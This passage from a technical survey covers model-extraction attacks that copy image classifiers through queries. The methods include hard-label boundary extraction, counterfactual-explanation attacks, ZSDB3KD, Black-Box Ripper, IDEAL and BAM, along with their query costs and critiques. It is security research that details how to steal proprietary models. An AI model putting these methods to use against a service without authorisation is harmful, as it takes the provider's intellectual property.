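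The four-layer network is small, with 13,546 parameters, but copying it took about 5.3 billion queries. That is about 390,000 per parameter, compared with 20 for the linear classifier. At Google's 2016 minimum price, the queries would cost about $2.7 million. Nearly all of them go into collecting bends, at roughly 265,000 queries per bend, because the copier has to measure two normals with 784 components each. Going from four to six hidden layers multiplied the number of bends by 20. Errors in earlier layers also accumulate and affect deeper ones, and bends from different units can look as though they belong together.

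Extraction is far easier when the classifier returns logits, because the copier can detect a unit switching anywhere along a path, not only on the decision boundary, by looking for a change in slope. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues used this method in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) to extract a network with 16,721 parameters and two hidden layers in 98 minutes. They also cite an earlier extraction of a network with 100,480 parameters, which took about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter, but that network had only one hidden layer and was trained on random data.

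The hard-label attacks also assume that the copier knows the number and size of the layers, that it can send any real numbers as inputs, and that the target computes with high precision. Two papers from September 2026 address the first assumption: *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and, for convolutional networks, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026). An image service that accepts only ordinary picture files would still violate the second assumption. The copier could change inputs only in steps of one brightness level, which makes it hard to measure the boundary's normal precisely.

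### Explanations that hand out boundary points

Some providers give counterfactual explanations, so the copier doesn't have to find the boundary by bisection. A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original that the classifier puts in a different class. For example, a bank may tell a rejected applicant that an extra $10,000 of income would have secured the loan.

One counterfactual can be enough to copy a linear classifier. The shortest path from a point to a hyperplane meets it at a right angle, so the closest counterfactual gives both a boundary point and the normal. Providers may return a point slightly past the boundary to make the new class clearer, which leaves the boundary's exact position unknown. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) solves this by also requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual. If the provider overshoots equally in both directions, the boundary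 lies halfway between the two counterfactuals, and the copy agrees with the target on every input.

The line from an input to its counterfactual need not meet the boundary at a right angle if the provider measures changes differently, for example by adding up the changes to all features. The smallest change then often affects only one feature. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) gives a method for recovering the hyperplane in such cases. The copier first uses one query to learn the direction in which counterfactuals differ from their inputs. Two inputs that differ only along this direction lead to the same boundary point, so knowing it lets the copier avoid wasting a query. With p features, p more queries then give enough boundary points to solve for the hyperplane exactly. For 784 features, the method takes 785 queries in total, as many as with soft labels.

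Curved boundaries are harder. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the closest counterfactual still reveals the boundary's tangent plane at that point. A copier can therefore approximate the boundary with flat pieces. If the favourable region is convex and its boundary smooth, the expected share of inputs on which the copy disagrees with the target shrinks at least as fast as

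n^(−2/(d−1))

for a large number n of random queries. With 11 features, halving this error bound takes 32 times as many queries. With 784, it takes about 2³⁹¹ times as many, so the guarantee is useful for small tables of data but not for images. A copier may do better in practice, since the formula gives only an upper limit on the error.

Dissanayake and Dutta's Counterfactual Clamping Attack needs counterfactuals that are near the boundary but not necessarily the closest. It also works when only rejected applicants receive them, which is probably the usual case. Training on these points as ordinary examples of accepted applicants tends to put the copy's boundary too far on the rejected side, because training leaves some distance between the boundary and the examples. The attack instead uses a loss that keeps the copy's boundary close to the counterfactuals.

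This can work because the outputs of both models change at a limited rate. If the models' outputs match at a point w and change by at most γ₁ and γ₂ per unit of distance, then at another point x they differ by at most (γ₁ + γ₂) times the distance from w to x. For example, if both rates are 1, the outputs differ by at most 0.2 at a distance of 0.1 from w. In tests on four tabular datasets, including census incomes and credit records, the attack achieved higher fidelity than training on counterfactuals as ordinary examples.

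### When the target sometimes answers wrongly

Bisection is fragile if some labels are wrong, because one wrong label can permanently send the search into the wrong half. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, all 20 steps are correct only about 1% of the time.

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, give a bound on the cost of overcoming such errors. Suppose that with reliable answers, a learner needs q queries to reach a chosen error rate with probability at least 1 − δ. If the chance of a wrong answer is at most φ for every input, and φ is below 1/2, then

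Q = 8/(1 − 2φ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries are enough to reach the same error rate with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For φ = 0.2, q = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, Q is about 256,000. At φ = 0.45 it rises to 9.2 million. For the linear example with q = 15,700, an error rate of 20% raises the cost to about 5 million.

The formula has the form one would expect if the copier repeats each query, here 256 times for each of the 1,000 queries, and takes the majority answer. A standard calculation suggests that 64 repetitions would be enough if the errors are independent, so the constant 8 is larger than necessary.

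The theorem describes each answer as a random variable but doesn't state that errors on repeated queries must be independent. A majority vote needs them to be at least nearly independent, and requiring φ to be below 1/2 doesn't guarantee this. A provider could pick 20% of inputs at random, once, and always return false labels for them. Each input would have a 20% chance of being among them, but repeating a query 256 times would return the same label every time, so a majority vote couldn't correct the errors.

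The copier could query slightly altered inputs instead. This works if errors on neighbouring inputs are independent and the alterations don't cross the boundary. But if the false labels cover whole regions, the neighbours' labels are wrong too. The copier then learns the boundary that the interface displays rather than the model's own, which may be good enough for someone who only wants to imitate the service.

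Pei and colleagues count a service's ordinary mispredictions among the imperfect answers that their theorem covers. But a trained network normally makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input, so the repetition argument applies to random noise and not to these mistakes. The bound also does not determine q, and they give no value for it for the image classifiers they attack. Their method for copying those classifiers sends each generated input only once, so their experiments don't test the bound.

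## Pushing random noise away from the boundary

Most image classifiers are too complex to reconstruct exactly from boundary points, but a copier can still use hard labels to measure how far an input is from the boundary. Wang built two methods on these distances. DB3KD (decision-based black-box knowledge distillation) uses them to replace the probabilities that the target doesn't return, but it needs the target's training images. The zero-shot version, ZSDB3KD, needs no images because it starts from random noise and changes it step by step to increase its distance from the boundary. The result is meant to resemble the training data.

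### Distance as a substitute for probability

In a linear classifier, distances and logits are directly related. If class m has the highest logit at an input, the distance from there to the surface where class n has an equal logit is

rₙ = (zₘ − zₙ) / ‖wₘ − wₙ‖

where wₘ and wₙ are the weights of the two classes and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers. In the three-class example on the plane, A's logit at (3, 2) is 1 higher than B's and their weights differ by a list of length √2, which gives the distance of 0.71. Soft labels depend only on the gaps between logits, so a copier who knew these lengths could calculate the soft label from the distances. A deep network has no fixed length to divide by. Wang argues that the relationship still holds roughly, so that a class should get more probability the closer the input is to its region.

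Wang compares three measures of the distance from an image to another class:

- The sample distance is the distance to the nearest real image of that class. It takes no queries, so it reflects the data and not the target.
- For what Wang calls the boundary distance, the copier draws lines from the image to real images of the other class, finds a boundary point on each line by bisection, and takes the closest of these points. The result is usually too long, because the closest point on the boundary is unlikely to be on any of the lines.
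- The minimal boundary distance corrects this by moving the points along the boundary until they get no closer to the image.

To move a point along the boundary, the copier needs to know which direction is at right angles to it. A copier who could see inside the target would calculate this direction as a gradient. With hard labels, the copier can make a zeroth-order gradient estimate, which infers the direction from the target's answers to slightly altered inputs. At a boundary point b, the copier draws Q random directions u₁ to u_Q, takes a tiny step in each, and computes

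g = (1/Q) Σ s_q u_q

where s_q is +1 if the target puts the altered input in the other class and −1 if it doesn't. Directions that lead into the other class count positively and the rest count negatively, so the average tends to point straight across the boundary.

The copier then takes a small step from b along g and bisects the line from there back to the image. In the example on the plane, bisection between (3, 2) and (2, 4) led to the boundary point (2.67, 2.67), which is 0.745 from (3, 2). A step of length 0.2 into B's region, followed by another bisection, gives (2.63, 2.63), which is 0.731 away. Further rounds bring the distance closer to the minimum of 0.707.

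Wang uses 200 random directions per estimate, which is few for an image. If the boundary is flat, a standard calculation shows that the estimate is about 68° away from the correct direction for 28-by-28-pixel images and about 78° away for CIFAR-10's colour images, where 90° would make it useless. Because the errors are random, many small steps still make progress, and each estimate takes far fewer queries than measuring the boundary's normal one component at a time.

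### Turning distances into soft labels

Let S be the sum of 1/rₙ over all classes other than the predicted class m. Wang gives the image the artificial logits

aₘ = 1/S for the predicted class

aₙ = (1/rₙ)/S² for every other class n

and applies the softmax to them. Suppose there are three classes and an image is 2 away from one rival class and 4 away from the other. Then S is 0.75, the logits are 1.33, 0.89 and 0.44, and the soft label is about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If both distances double, all three logits double too, and the soft label becomes about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The predicted class therefore gets more probability when the image is far from every rival, and a closer rival gets more than a distant one.

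Wang also wanted the predicted class's logit to increase with the sum of the distances, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Distances of 1 and 10 have a larger sum than 2 and 4 but give a smaller logit (0.91 instead of 1.33), because the closest rival has the most influence on S. This may be an advantage, since an image very close to one rival is ambiguous however far away the others are.

The artificial soft labels preserve the order of the classes better than they preserve the actual probabilities. For the point (3, 2), the true soft label is 67%, 24% and 9%. Its distances to B and C are 0.71 and 2.24, and the formula converts these to 39%, 35% and 26%. Wang trains at a temperature of 0.3, which sharpens this to 52%, 34% and 13%. The labels also change if pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, because all distances are then 255 times as long. The same formula then turns almost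 every soft label into a hard one unless the copier adjusts the temperature.

### Results with the original training images

Wang first tested the artificial labels on the target's own training images. Each copy trained on both the true labels and the soft labels. The table gives the copies' accuracy in per cent. The "half" and "quarter" copies have half and a quarter of the target's filters in each layer. FLOWERS102 is a collection of flower photographs in 102 classes.

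| Task and copy | True labels only | Target's real soft labels | Sample distance | Boundary distance | Minimal boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, half | 99.11 | 99.33 | 99.15 | 99.51 | 99.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST, half | 90.21 | 90.82 | 90.86 | 90.68 | 91.45 |
| CIFAR-10, half | 77.28 | 77.81 | 77.66 | 77.92 | 78.30 |
| CIFAR-10, quarter | 72.21 | 73.14 | 72.78 | 72.94 | 73.78 |
| FLOWERS102, ResNet-18 | 92.18 | 94.05 | 93.18 | 93.30 | 93.77 |

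With the minimal boundary distance, the artificial labels beat ordinary distillation on every dataset except the flowers, even though ordinary distillation uses the target's real probabilities. The margin on CIFAR-100 was narrow, at 77.31% to 77.18%. Wang suggests that for some problems the distance to the boundary may contain more information than the softmax output.

The evidence for this is thin. The differences from ordinary distillation are mostly well under one percentage point. Wang also tried several query budgets for the minimal boundary distance and reported the best test accuracy, which favours that method. The experiment does support the weaker claim that distances can provide much of the benefit of probabilities. As a control, Wang built soft labels from random distances. The half-size CIFAR-10 copy then reached 77.04%, slightly less than with true labels alone, so the improvement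 depends on using real distances.

As expected, the distances are also shorter to similar classes. An 8 is closer to the region of 9 than to that of 1, and a dog is closer to cat than to truck. More queries shorten the measured distances but barely change their ratios. Accuracy therefore varied little between 1,000 and 20,000 queries per image, and was almost as high with bisection alone, which takes around 100 queries by Wang's count.

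### From noise to a transfer set

Without training images, the copier has nothing to measure distances from. ZSDB3KD therefore makes its own images before labelling them:

1. The copier generates random noise images and asks the target to label them.
2. For a noise image in class m, the copier bisects the lines to a batch of noise images in other classes, which gives a set of points on the boundary of m.
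3. The copier moves these points along the boundary as before and keeps the one closest to the image.
4. At that point, the copier estimates the direction that leads out of m, and moves the image a step in the opposite direction.
5. The copier repeats steps 2 to 4 until the distance stops growing or the queries run out.
6. The copier measures the finished image's distance to every other class, builds a soft label from these distances, and trains the copy on the result.

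In the example on the plane, the boundary point nearest to (3, 2) is (2.5, 2.5), so the shortest way out of A's region is up and to the left. A step of length 1 in the opposite direction moves the point to (3.71, 1.29) and increases its distance to the boundary from 0.71 to 1.71.

Making an image requires only the distance to the nearest boundary, whichever class is on the other side, while labelling it requires a separate distance for each class. Wang's published code has separate scripts for the two tasks.

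Wang made 8,000 images per class, moving each image up to 40 times for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and up to 100 times for CIFAR-10. Wang doesn't explain how to find starting noise for classes that the target almost never assigns to noise, such as sneakers in Roberts and colleagues' experiment. A copier could save queries by finding a few noise images that the target assigns to such a class and varying them.

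### How well the copies work

The copies reached 96.54% accuracy on MNIST, 72.31% on Fashion-MNIST and 59.46% on CIFAR-10. The table compares them with their targets and with the white-box method from *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks* (Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues, 2019), which uses the target's parameters. All figures are from Wang.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
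|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 99.33% | 91.63% | 79.30% |
| Copy trained on original images and true labels | 99.11% | 90.21% | 77.28% |
| Copy from the white-box method | 98.77% | 79.62% | 69.56% |
| Copy from ZSDB3KD | 96.54% | 72.31% | 59.46% |
| Copy from ZSDB3KD without augmentation | 94.20% | 67.24% | 37.58% |

Wang compares the CIFAR-10 result with the 13.53% that unshaped noise achieved with hard labels. Augmentation, rather than pushing the noise, accounts for 22 points of the improvement. Wang shifted, mirrored and rotated the finished images, and when a change moved an image into another class, used the boundary search to bring it back.

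Varying the number of steps without augmentation is a better test of the pushing. With 10 steps per image, the CIFAR-10 copy reached only about 15% accuracy, hardly more than with unshaped noise, although it had soft labels built from distances. After 70 steps it reached 37%. The soft labels are therefore of little use on noise that has barely moved, and the pushing itself clearly helps. The effect was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was just under 58% after 5 steps and about 7 points higher after 40.

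Increasing the number of images from 1,000 to 8,000 per class also raised accuracy, from 61.39% to 67.24% on Fashion-MNIST and from under 28% to 37.58% on CIFAR-10, again without augmentation. On MNIST, 1,000 images per class were already enough for 94%.

Pushing noise away from the boundary only partly makes up for not having the target's probabilities. Using soft labels from the target, Roberts and colleagues got a better copy on Fashion-MNIST with unshaped noise, and Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty got a better one on CIFAR-10 with balanced and augmented noise, than pushing did without soft labels, though the targets and training procedures were different.

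### The number of queries

Labelling the images for one ten-class task with ZSDB3KD could take up to 400 million queries, which would cost $200,000 at Google's 2016 minimum price. Wang made 80,000 images for each task and allowed up to 5,000 queries to measure an image's distances.

Making the images takes extra queries. The limit of 5,000 queries also applies to each search for the nearest boundary point, and the image moves after each search. If all 100 searches for a CIFAR-10 image used all 5,000 queries, making the 80,000 images would take 40 billion queries. Augmentation adds more, since Wang's procedures can turn one CIFAR-10 image into at least 45 versions, all of which need labels.

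In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) say that ZSDB3KD needs 4,000 million queries, compared with 8 million for their own method, DFMS-HL. They don't show how they arrived at the 4,000 million, which is ten times the 400 million calculated above. It would make sense if they assumed 5,000 queries for each of the ten classes. In *IDEAL*, Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022) give a lower estimate of about 1,000 queries per soft label on MNIST, or 80 million for the whole set.

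ZSDB3KD can also run on a smaller budget. When Zhang and colleagues ran it, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 32.18% with 250,000 queries and 56.39% with 10 million. The second figure is close to Wang's 59.46%, although Zhang and colleagues attacked a different, more accurate target. Most of the queries in Wang's experiment may therefore have been unnecessary. A more accurate target doesn't guarantee a better copy. Sanyal and colleagues list 50.18% for ZSDB3KD against a target with 93.65% accuracy.

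### Whether far from the boundary means close to the data

Wang pushes noise away from the boundary to make it more like the training data. Wang reasons that a target learns to separate its training images, so they should usually lie much farther from the boundary than noise does. Wang offers no measurements comparing the distances of noise and training images.

An image far from the boundary doesn't necessarily resemble the training images, even if they do lie farther away. With a two-class linear classifier, for example, the noise can always move farther from the flat boundary, so the distance has no maximum. Two classifiers can also have the same boundary but very different training data, and ZSDB3KD would move the noise the same way for both.

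Limits on pixel values would stop the push, but in the wrong place. If every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, the point farthest from a flat boundary has each pixel at 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its weight, so all noise images in a class would end up as the same picture. A curved boundary can enclose a region, so that the push ends somewhere in the middle. That point depends on the shape of the region, which may extend far beyond the training data.

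There is also reason to doubt that training images are far from the boundary. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked how far images were from the boundary during training, using DeepFool, an algorithm that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation. Distances rose sharply in the first pass through the training data, then fell and never returned to this peak, even while accuracy was still improving. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary, and misclassified images were closer than correctly classified ones.

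Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) report more recent measurements that agree, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They looked for the smallest change that would move a CIFAR-10 test image across the boundary, then the smallest change at right angles to that one, and so on. For networks trained in the usual way, even the fiftieth change was hard to see. The boundary also stayed close when they combined the directions at random. Natural images are therefore near the boundary in many directions at once, although 50 is a small fraction of the space's 3,072 dimensions.

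The distance to the boundary depends strongly on how the provider trained the target. Both groups also tested adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly classify images altered to cause errors, and found that it kept the boundary much farther from the images. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected this distance much more than the network's architecture or accuracy did. A copier usually doesn't know which method the provider used.

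Neither study measured noise images, so Wang's comparison could still be true if noise is even closer to the boundary than photographs are. But the explanation that training pushes the boundary far from the data doesn't hold for ordinary networks.

A further objection is that networks can be very confident about images that don't resemble their training data. *Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) used an image generator trained on cats and dogs to search for pictures that a classifier of monkey species would label confidently. One search began with a dog and ended with a picture that doesn't really look like a monkey, but the classifier identified it as a bald uakari with 99.98% confidence. The dog's snout had become a red patch, apparently in place of the uakari's red face. In another search, the classifier identified a cat surrounded by leaves and branches as a common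 squirrel monkey with 99.37% confidence. Most of the images that Nayak and colleagues made by reading the target's parameters also looked nothing like the real data, although a few had visible patterns of a bird, cat, car or deer.

The best evidence for Wang's explanation comes from MNIST, where the noise images developed sharper edges and turned into recognisable digits as the number of steps increased. The average of 1,000 images from each class also looked like a digit, with a quality comparable to the results of white-box methods. This evidence is strong because the copier had used only hard labels and had no examples of digits.

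Zhang and colleagues, however, found that their ZSDB3KD images for MNIST had no meaningful patterns and were all very similar. This is probably because their MNIST experiments allowed only 25,000 queries, enough for five searches at Wang's limit of 5,000 each. Their result therefore shows that the method fails with few queries, and doesn't refute Wang's images.

But pushing can produce recognisable digits without bringing the noise closer to the training data. With a linear digit classifier, pushing adds the difference between two classes' weights to the noise, and such weights often look like blurred digits. A neural network could produce a similar effect by responding to strokes in typical places. Pushing would then strengthen the patterns that the target uses to recognise a class, whether or not the whole image became realistic. On MNIST these patterns happen to look like digits, but for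 a monkey class they can be a red patch in the right position.

This explanation fits the results better than Wang's. It explains why more steps help and why unrealistic images can train useful copies. It also suggests why CIFAR-10 is harder, since a copy that learns only the strongest patterns of each class will miss many of the combinations that distinguish real cats from real dogs. No one has tested it directly on ZSDB3KD, for example by measuring how far the finished images are from the nearest training images.

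### Confidence measured inside the target

ZSDB3KD is one of several methods that look for inputs a classifier assigns clearly to one class. The methods differ mainly in which model's confidence they use and how they measure it.

The white-box method of Nayak and colleagues was the starting point. It also turns noise into training images, but uses the target's parameters to calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. Nayak and colleagues first choose a soft label, then change the noise until the target's output matches it, rather than simply maximising the target's confidence. This gives the search a natural stopping point, which Wang's push doesn't have.

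To choose realistic soft labels, they estimate how similar the target considers two classes to be. Each class has its own list of weights in the network's last layer, and the similarity of classes i and j is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

C(i, j) = wᵢ·wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

They rescale these values and use them to set up a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random lists of probabilities that add up to one. A soft label for dog then tends to give more of the remaining probability to cat than to aeroplane. A scaling factor controls how concentrated the labels are. Very small values put nearly all the probability on one class, and the researchers recommend larger ones because these give more varied images.

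A copier who sees only hard labels cannot read the target's weights or tell when the target's output matches a chosen soft label. ZSDB3KD instead pushes random noise in the direction that the target classifies with greater confidence, then works out the soft label.

### Confidence returned by the target

Black-Box Ripper, the method of Bărbălău and colleagues, needs the target's probabilities but not its parameters. The copier also needs surrogate data, which makes this data-free only in the looser sense. The copier first trains an image generator on the surrogate data. For each training image, the copier picks a class at random and searches for a generator input v that makes the target confident in that class. The aim is to minimise the squared error

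V(v) = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ are the target's probabilities for the generated image and y is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others.

The search imitates evolution. The copier generates 30 random inputs, keeps the ten with the smallest error, and replaces the other 20 with slightly altered copies of these ten. The search ends after ten rounds, or earlier if the error drops below 0.02. With ten classes, an error of 0.02 corresponds to a confidence of roughly 87% to 90%, depending on how the remaining probability is distributed. A single image can take about 230 queries, but Bărbălău and colleagues were trying to maximise accuracy and didn't limit how many they used.

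Black-Box Ripper was tested on a CIFAR-10 target that had 82.5% accuracy, with CIFAR-100 photographs from classes that don't occur in CIFAR-10 as surrogate data. With 90 such classes, the copy reached 79.0%, compared with 74.5% for Knockoff Nets, which uses the photographs themselves as queries. The advantage was larger when the surrogate data was less varied. With only six classes, Black-Box Ripper reached 69.9% and Knockoff Nets 36.4%.

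They also trained copies on images from the same generator without the search, to measure its effect separately. For the monkey classifier, which was 77.4% accurate, the search raised the copy's accuracy from 57.3% to 69.4% with a generator of human faces, and from 65.0% to 71.6% with the generator of cats and dogs. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the copy's accuracy from 87.6% to 90.0% with one generator and from 78.3% to 86.1% with a weaker one.

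These comparisons isolate the effect of the search better than Wang's experiments do, because both copies train on images from the same generator. But confidence may not explain all of the improvement, because picking the classes at random also balances them, and Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty had found that balancing alone improves copies considerably.

The confident soft labels probably contribute little. When the target assigns 99% to one class, its output is almost a hard label, and the ratios between the other classes have little effect on training. The search helps mainly by producing images that contain a clear pattern for a known class. This would also explain why methods with hard labels can benefit from confident images.

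### Confidence of the copy

IDEAL, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses the copy's confidence instead of the target's. The copier can read the copy's parameters, so generating images requires no queries to the target. In each round, the copier trains a new generator to produce images that the current copy confidently assigns to randomly chosen classes. The copier then sends a batch of these images to the target, one query per image, and trains the copy on the hard labels the target returns.

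The generator's loss for C classes is

L = −log q_y + (λ/C) Σₖ q̄ₖ log q̄ₖ

where q_y is the copy's probability for the chosen class, averaged over the batch after taking the logarithm, and q̄ₖ is the copy's average probability for class k. The first term rewards confidence. The other term is smallest when all classes are equally common, and λ, which Zhang and colleagues set to 5, determines its weight. They train the generator for only five steps per round, because more training fits the images too closely to the copy, including its mistakes.

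This works even though an untrained copy's confidence means nothing, because the target supplies the labels. In the first rounds, the generator produces patterns that the copy arbitrarily associates with a class. If the target's label differs from the copy's confident prediction, the copy learns from a clear mistake. As training continues, the copy's confidence becomes a better guide to the target's.

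This method needs far fewer queries. Against an MNIST target with 99.27% accuracy, the copy reached 96.32% with 25,000 queries, close to what Wang achieved with many millions. Against a CIFAR-10 target with 84.76% accuracy, it reached 65.61% with 250,000 queries. Zhang and colleagues also copied a digit classifier running on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and their copy was over 98% accurate after 10,000 queries.

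Removing the confidence term cut the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.82% to 10.68% for a stronger target. With only the balance term left, the generator can minimize its loss with images to which the copy assigns every class equal probability, so the loss doesn't push it to produce class-specific patterns. The drop therefore doesn't show that confidence is the best guide for choosing images. Removing the balance term instead lowered accuracy by 6 points, and keeping the same generator throughout lowered it by 13. Using a new generator in each round probably helps by preventing the images from becoming too similar.

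The table summarises how these methods use confidence. All four CIFAR-10 targets were versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and their accuracy ranged from roughly 79% to 85%.

| Method | Whose confidence guides the images | What the copier needs | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot knowledge distillation | The target's, calculated from its parameters | The target's parameters | 69.56% | Nayak and colleagues |
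| Black-Box Ripper | The target's, as returned with each answer | Soft labels and surrogate images | 69.9% to 79.0% | Bărbălău and colleagues |
| ZSDB3KD | The target's, inferred from boundary distance | Hard labels | 59.46% | Wang |
| IDEAL | The copy's | Hard labels | 65.61% | Zhang and colleagues |

Of the two methods that need only hard labels, IDEAL had the higher accuracy and used far fewer queries. Its target was more accurate than Wang's, so the accuracies aren't strictly comparable, but this can't explain the difference in queries. Wang uses thousands of queries to find out how confident the target is about a single image. IDEAL gets a rough substitute for that confidence from the copy, without querying the target, so it can use every query to label a new image.

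## Drawing synthetic samples toward the boundary

Images that a classifier confidently assigns to one class are less useful as queries if the copy already predicts the target's label, because training on them then changes the copy very little. Several methods therefore do the opposite of ZSDB3KD and move synthetic inputs toward the decision boundary, where the copy is more likely to be wrong.

### Where a query teaches the most

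Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The target assigns class A below 0.5 and class B above it, but the copy has its threshold at 0.6. The two models disagree only on inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. If the copier picks queries uniformly at random from the full range, nine in ten return a label that the copy already predicts. If it samples only between 0.55 and 0.65, half of the labels differ from the copy's predictions.

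The advantage grows as the copy improves. With the copy's threshold at 0.501, only one uniformly drawn query in a thousand falls in the disagreement region, but half of the queries drawn within 0.001 of that threshold do.

Pei and colleagues use this argument against methods such as IDEAL, which generate images that the copy classifies confidently. The target often gives such images the same label as the copy does, so these methods waste many queries.

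An answer that agrees with the copy can still be useful, because it rules out other possible thresholds. Suppose the copier knows only that 0.42 belongs to A and 0.78 to B, and sets the copy's threshold halfway between them, at 0.6. The target's threshold could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.78. *Can Subgraph Explanations Be Weaponized to Steal Graph Neural Networks?* (Nimase, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the disagreement region in this wider sense, as all inputs on which two models could differ while both matching every answer so far. A query at 0.6 returns B, which narrows the range to 0.42 to 0.6 and moves the copy's threshold to 0.51. This is bisection again, and the copy's boundary is the best place to query here because it lies in the middle of the remaining range.

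Nimase and colleagues also prove a bound for two-class models. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of answers needed to reduce the copy's error rate to ε is

N ≈ θ · d · log(1/ε)

where d measures how flexible the copy's type of model is and θ measures how large the disagreement region is compared with the error of the remaining models. For a single threshold, d is 1. θ is 2, because thresholds up to r away from the target's on either side disagree on a stretch of length 2r. The number of answers then grows with the logarithm of the precision, as in bisection, whereas random queries would need a number proportional to 1/ε.

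The theorem assumes that a model of the copy's type can match the target exactly, and that the queries cover the whole disagreement region in every round. The proof relies on this coverage and doesn't use distance to the boundary, so it supports spreading queries over the disagreement region, which isn't quite the same as querying near the boundary. It also leaves out the queries used to find suitable inputs.

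Disagreement may be more common for images than in the one-dimensional example. Jagielski and colleagues' copies of the same classifier agreed much less often on random inputs than on test images. A copier who starts from noise may therefore find many disagreements without searching for them. It is harder to find disagreements whose correction also improves the copy on real images.

### Two boundaries to search for

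"Near the boundary" can refer to the target's boundary or the copy's. The copier can find the target's boundary only by querying the target, for example by bisecting between inputs with different hard labels or by looking for soft labels that give the top classes similar probabilities. The copier can find the copy's boundary without querying the target, because it can read the copy's parameters and calculate how to change an input to make the copy less certain.

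Searching near the target's boundary and searching near the copy's boundary can both find disagreements. In the example where the target's threshold is 0.5 and the copy's is 0.6, the models disagree on half of the inputs within 0.05 of either threshold. But queries near the target's threshold reveal more about where it is. Two queries at 0.499 and 0.501 locate it almost exactly, while a query at 0.59, next to the copy's threshold, shows only that the target's threshold is below 0.59. If the copier always queries this close to the copy's boundary, the copy improves in small steps.

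An input near the copy's boundary is also near the target's only where the copy is already accurate. At the start, the copy's boundary depends mostly on its random initial weights, so an input's distance from it gives no information about the target's boundary. Later, the two boundaries may be close together around the training inputs but far apart elsewhere. Searching for the copy's boundary therefore becomes more useful as the copy improves, but it can miss mistakes where the copy is confidently wrong.

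### Searching for the target's boundary with soft labels

Boundary Aware Model-extraction, or BAM, searches for the target's boundary without a generator. Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, describe the procedure:

1. The copier creates a population of random inputs, usually 20,000.
2. The copier queries the target with all of them and adds them, with their soft labels, to the transfer set.
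3. The copier selects the 6,000 inputs whose highest class probability is lowest.
4. The copier makes several variants of each selected input by adding random noise, until there are 20,000 again.
5. The copier repeats steps 2 to 4 for 30 to 140 generations, then trains the copy on the whole transfer set.

The noise added to each input value is at most a tenth of that value's range in the current population, so the copier doesn't have to know what size of change is reasonable. Unlike in ZSDB3KD, every query adds an example to the transfer set.

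A point's highest class probability is only a rough guide to its distance from the boundary. In the three-class example on the plane, (5, 5) lies on the boundary between A and B, and its highest probability is 49.5%. The point (1.3, 1) lies inside A's region, 0.21 from the boundary, but its highest probability is only 40.3%, so BAM would select it over (5, 5). The lowest possible value, 33.3%, occurs at (1, 1), where all three regions meet.

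As a result, the population drifts first toward boundaries between two classes, then along them toward points where three or more classes meet. Biton Dor and Mirsky observed this and consider it useful, because the population explores the boundary on the way. The transfer set keeps the earlier generations, so it includes samples from along the way as well as the final ones. But the search eventually stops finding new parts of the boundary, and accuracy levels off. Biton Dor and Mirsky suggest restarting the search from fresh noise, though they didn't test this.

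BAM depends on soft labels. With hard labels, the highest probability is always 100%, and the copier would have no basis for selecting inputs.

Biton Dor and Mirsky tested BAM on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of ten monkey species, and ran Black-Box Ripper on the same targets:

| Task | Target's accuracy | BAM copy | BAM queries | Black-Box Ripper copy | Black-Box Ripper queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
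| Fashion-MNIST | 93.1% | 86.3% | 0.62 million | 83% | 410 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 74.6% | 0.82 million | 71% | 604 million |
| Monkey species | 90% | 73.5% | 1.41 million | 63% | 86 million |

The reduction in queries is large enough to outweigh most doubts about the comparison, but the lead in accuracy is less certain. The CIFAR-10 target was the network that Bărbălău and colleagues had attacked. Their own best copy reached 79.0% accuracy, higher than BAM's, but it used surrogate data, which BAM doesn't need. Biton Dor and Mirsky also ran the method of Truong and colleagues with its default settings and got 58% on CIFAR-10 after 10 million queries. Truong and colleagues had reached about 85% with a similar number of queries, but against a more accurate target.

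BAM's results also vary with the target. Three targets with other architectures had accuracies of 77% to 83%, but BAM's copies of them reached only 55% to 63% with a million queries. These were still more accurate than copies made by the other methods tested.

A different boundary search did much worse. CloudLeak alters existing images until they lie close to the boundary, and normally starts from real pictures and a pretrained model. Biton Dor and Mirsky wrote their own version and started it from a million images of uniform noise, or two million for the monkey dataset. The copy reached 74.9% on Fashion-MNIST, but only 19% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on the monkeys, where guessing gives 10%. Inputs near a boundary are evidently not enough, so how the copier finds them and how varied they are must matter too.

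### Searching for the copy's boundary with hard labels

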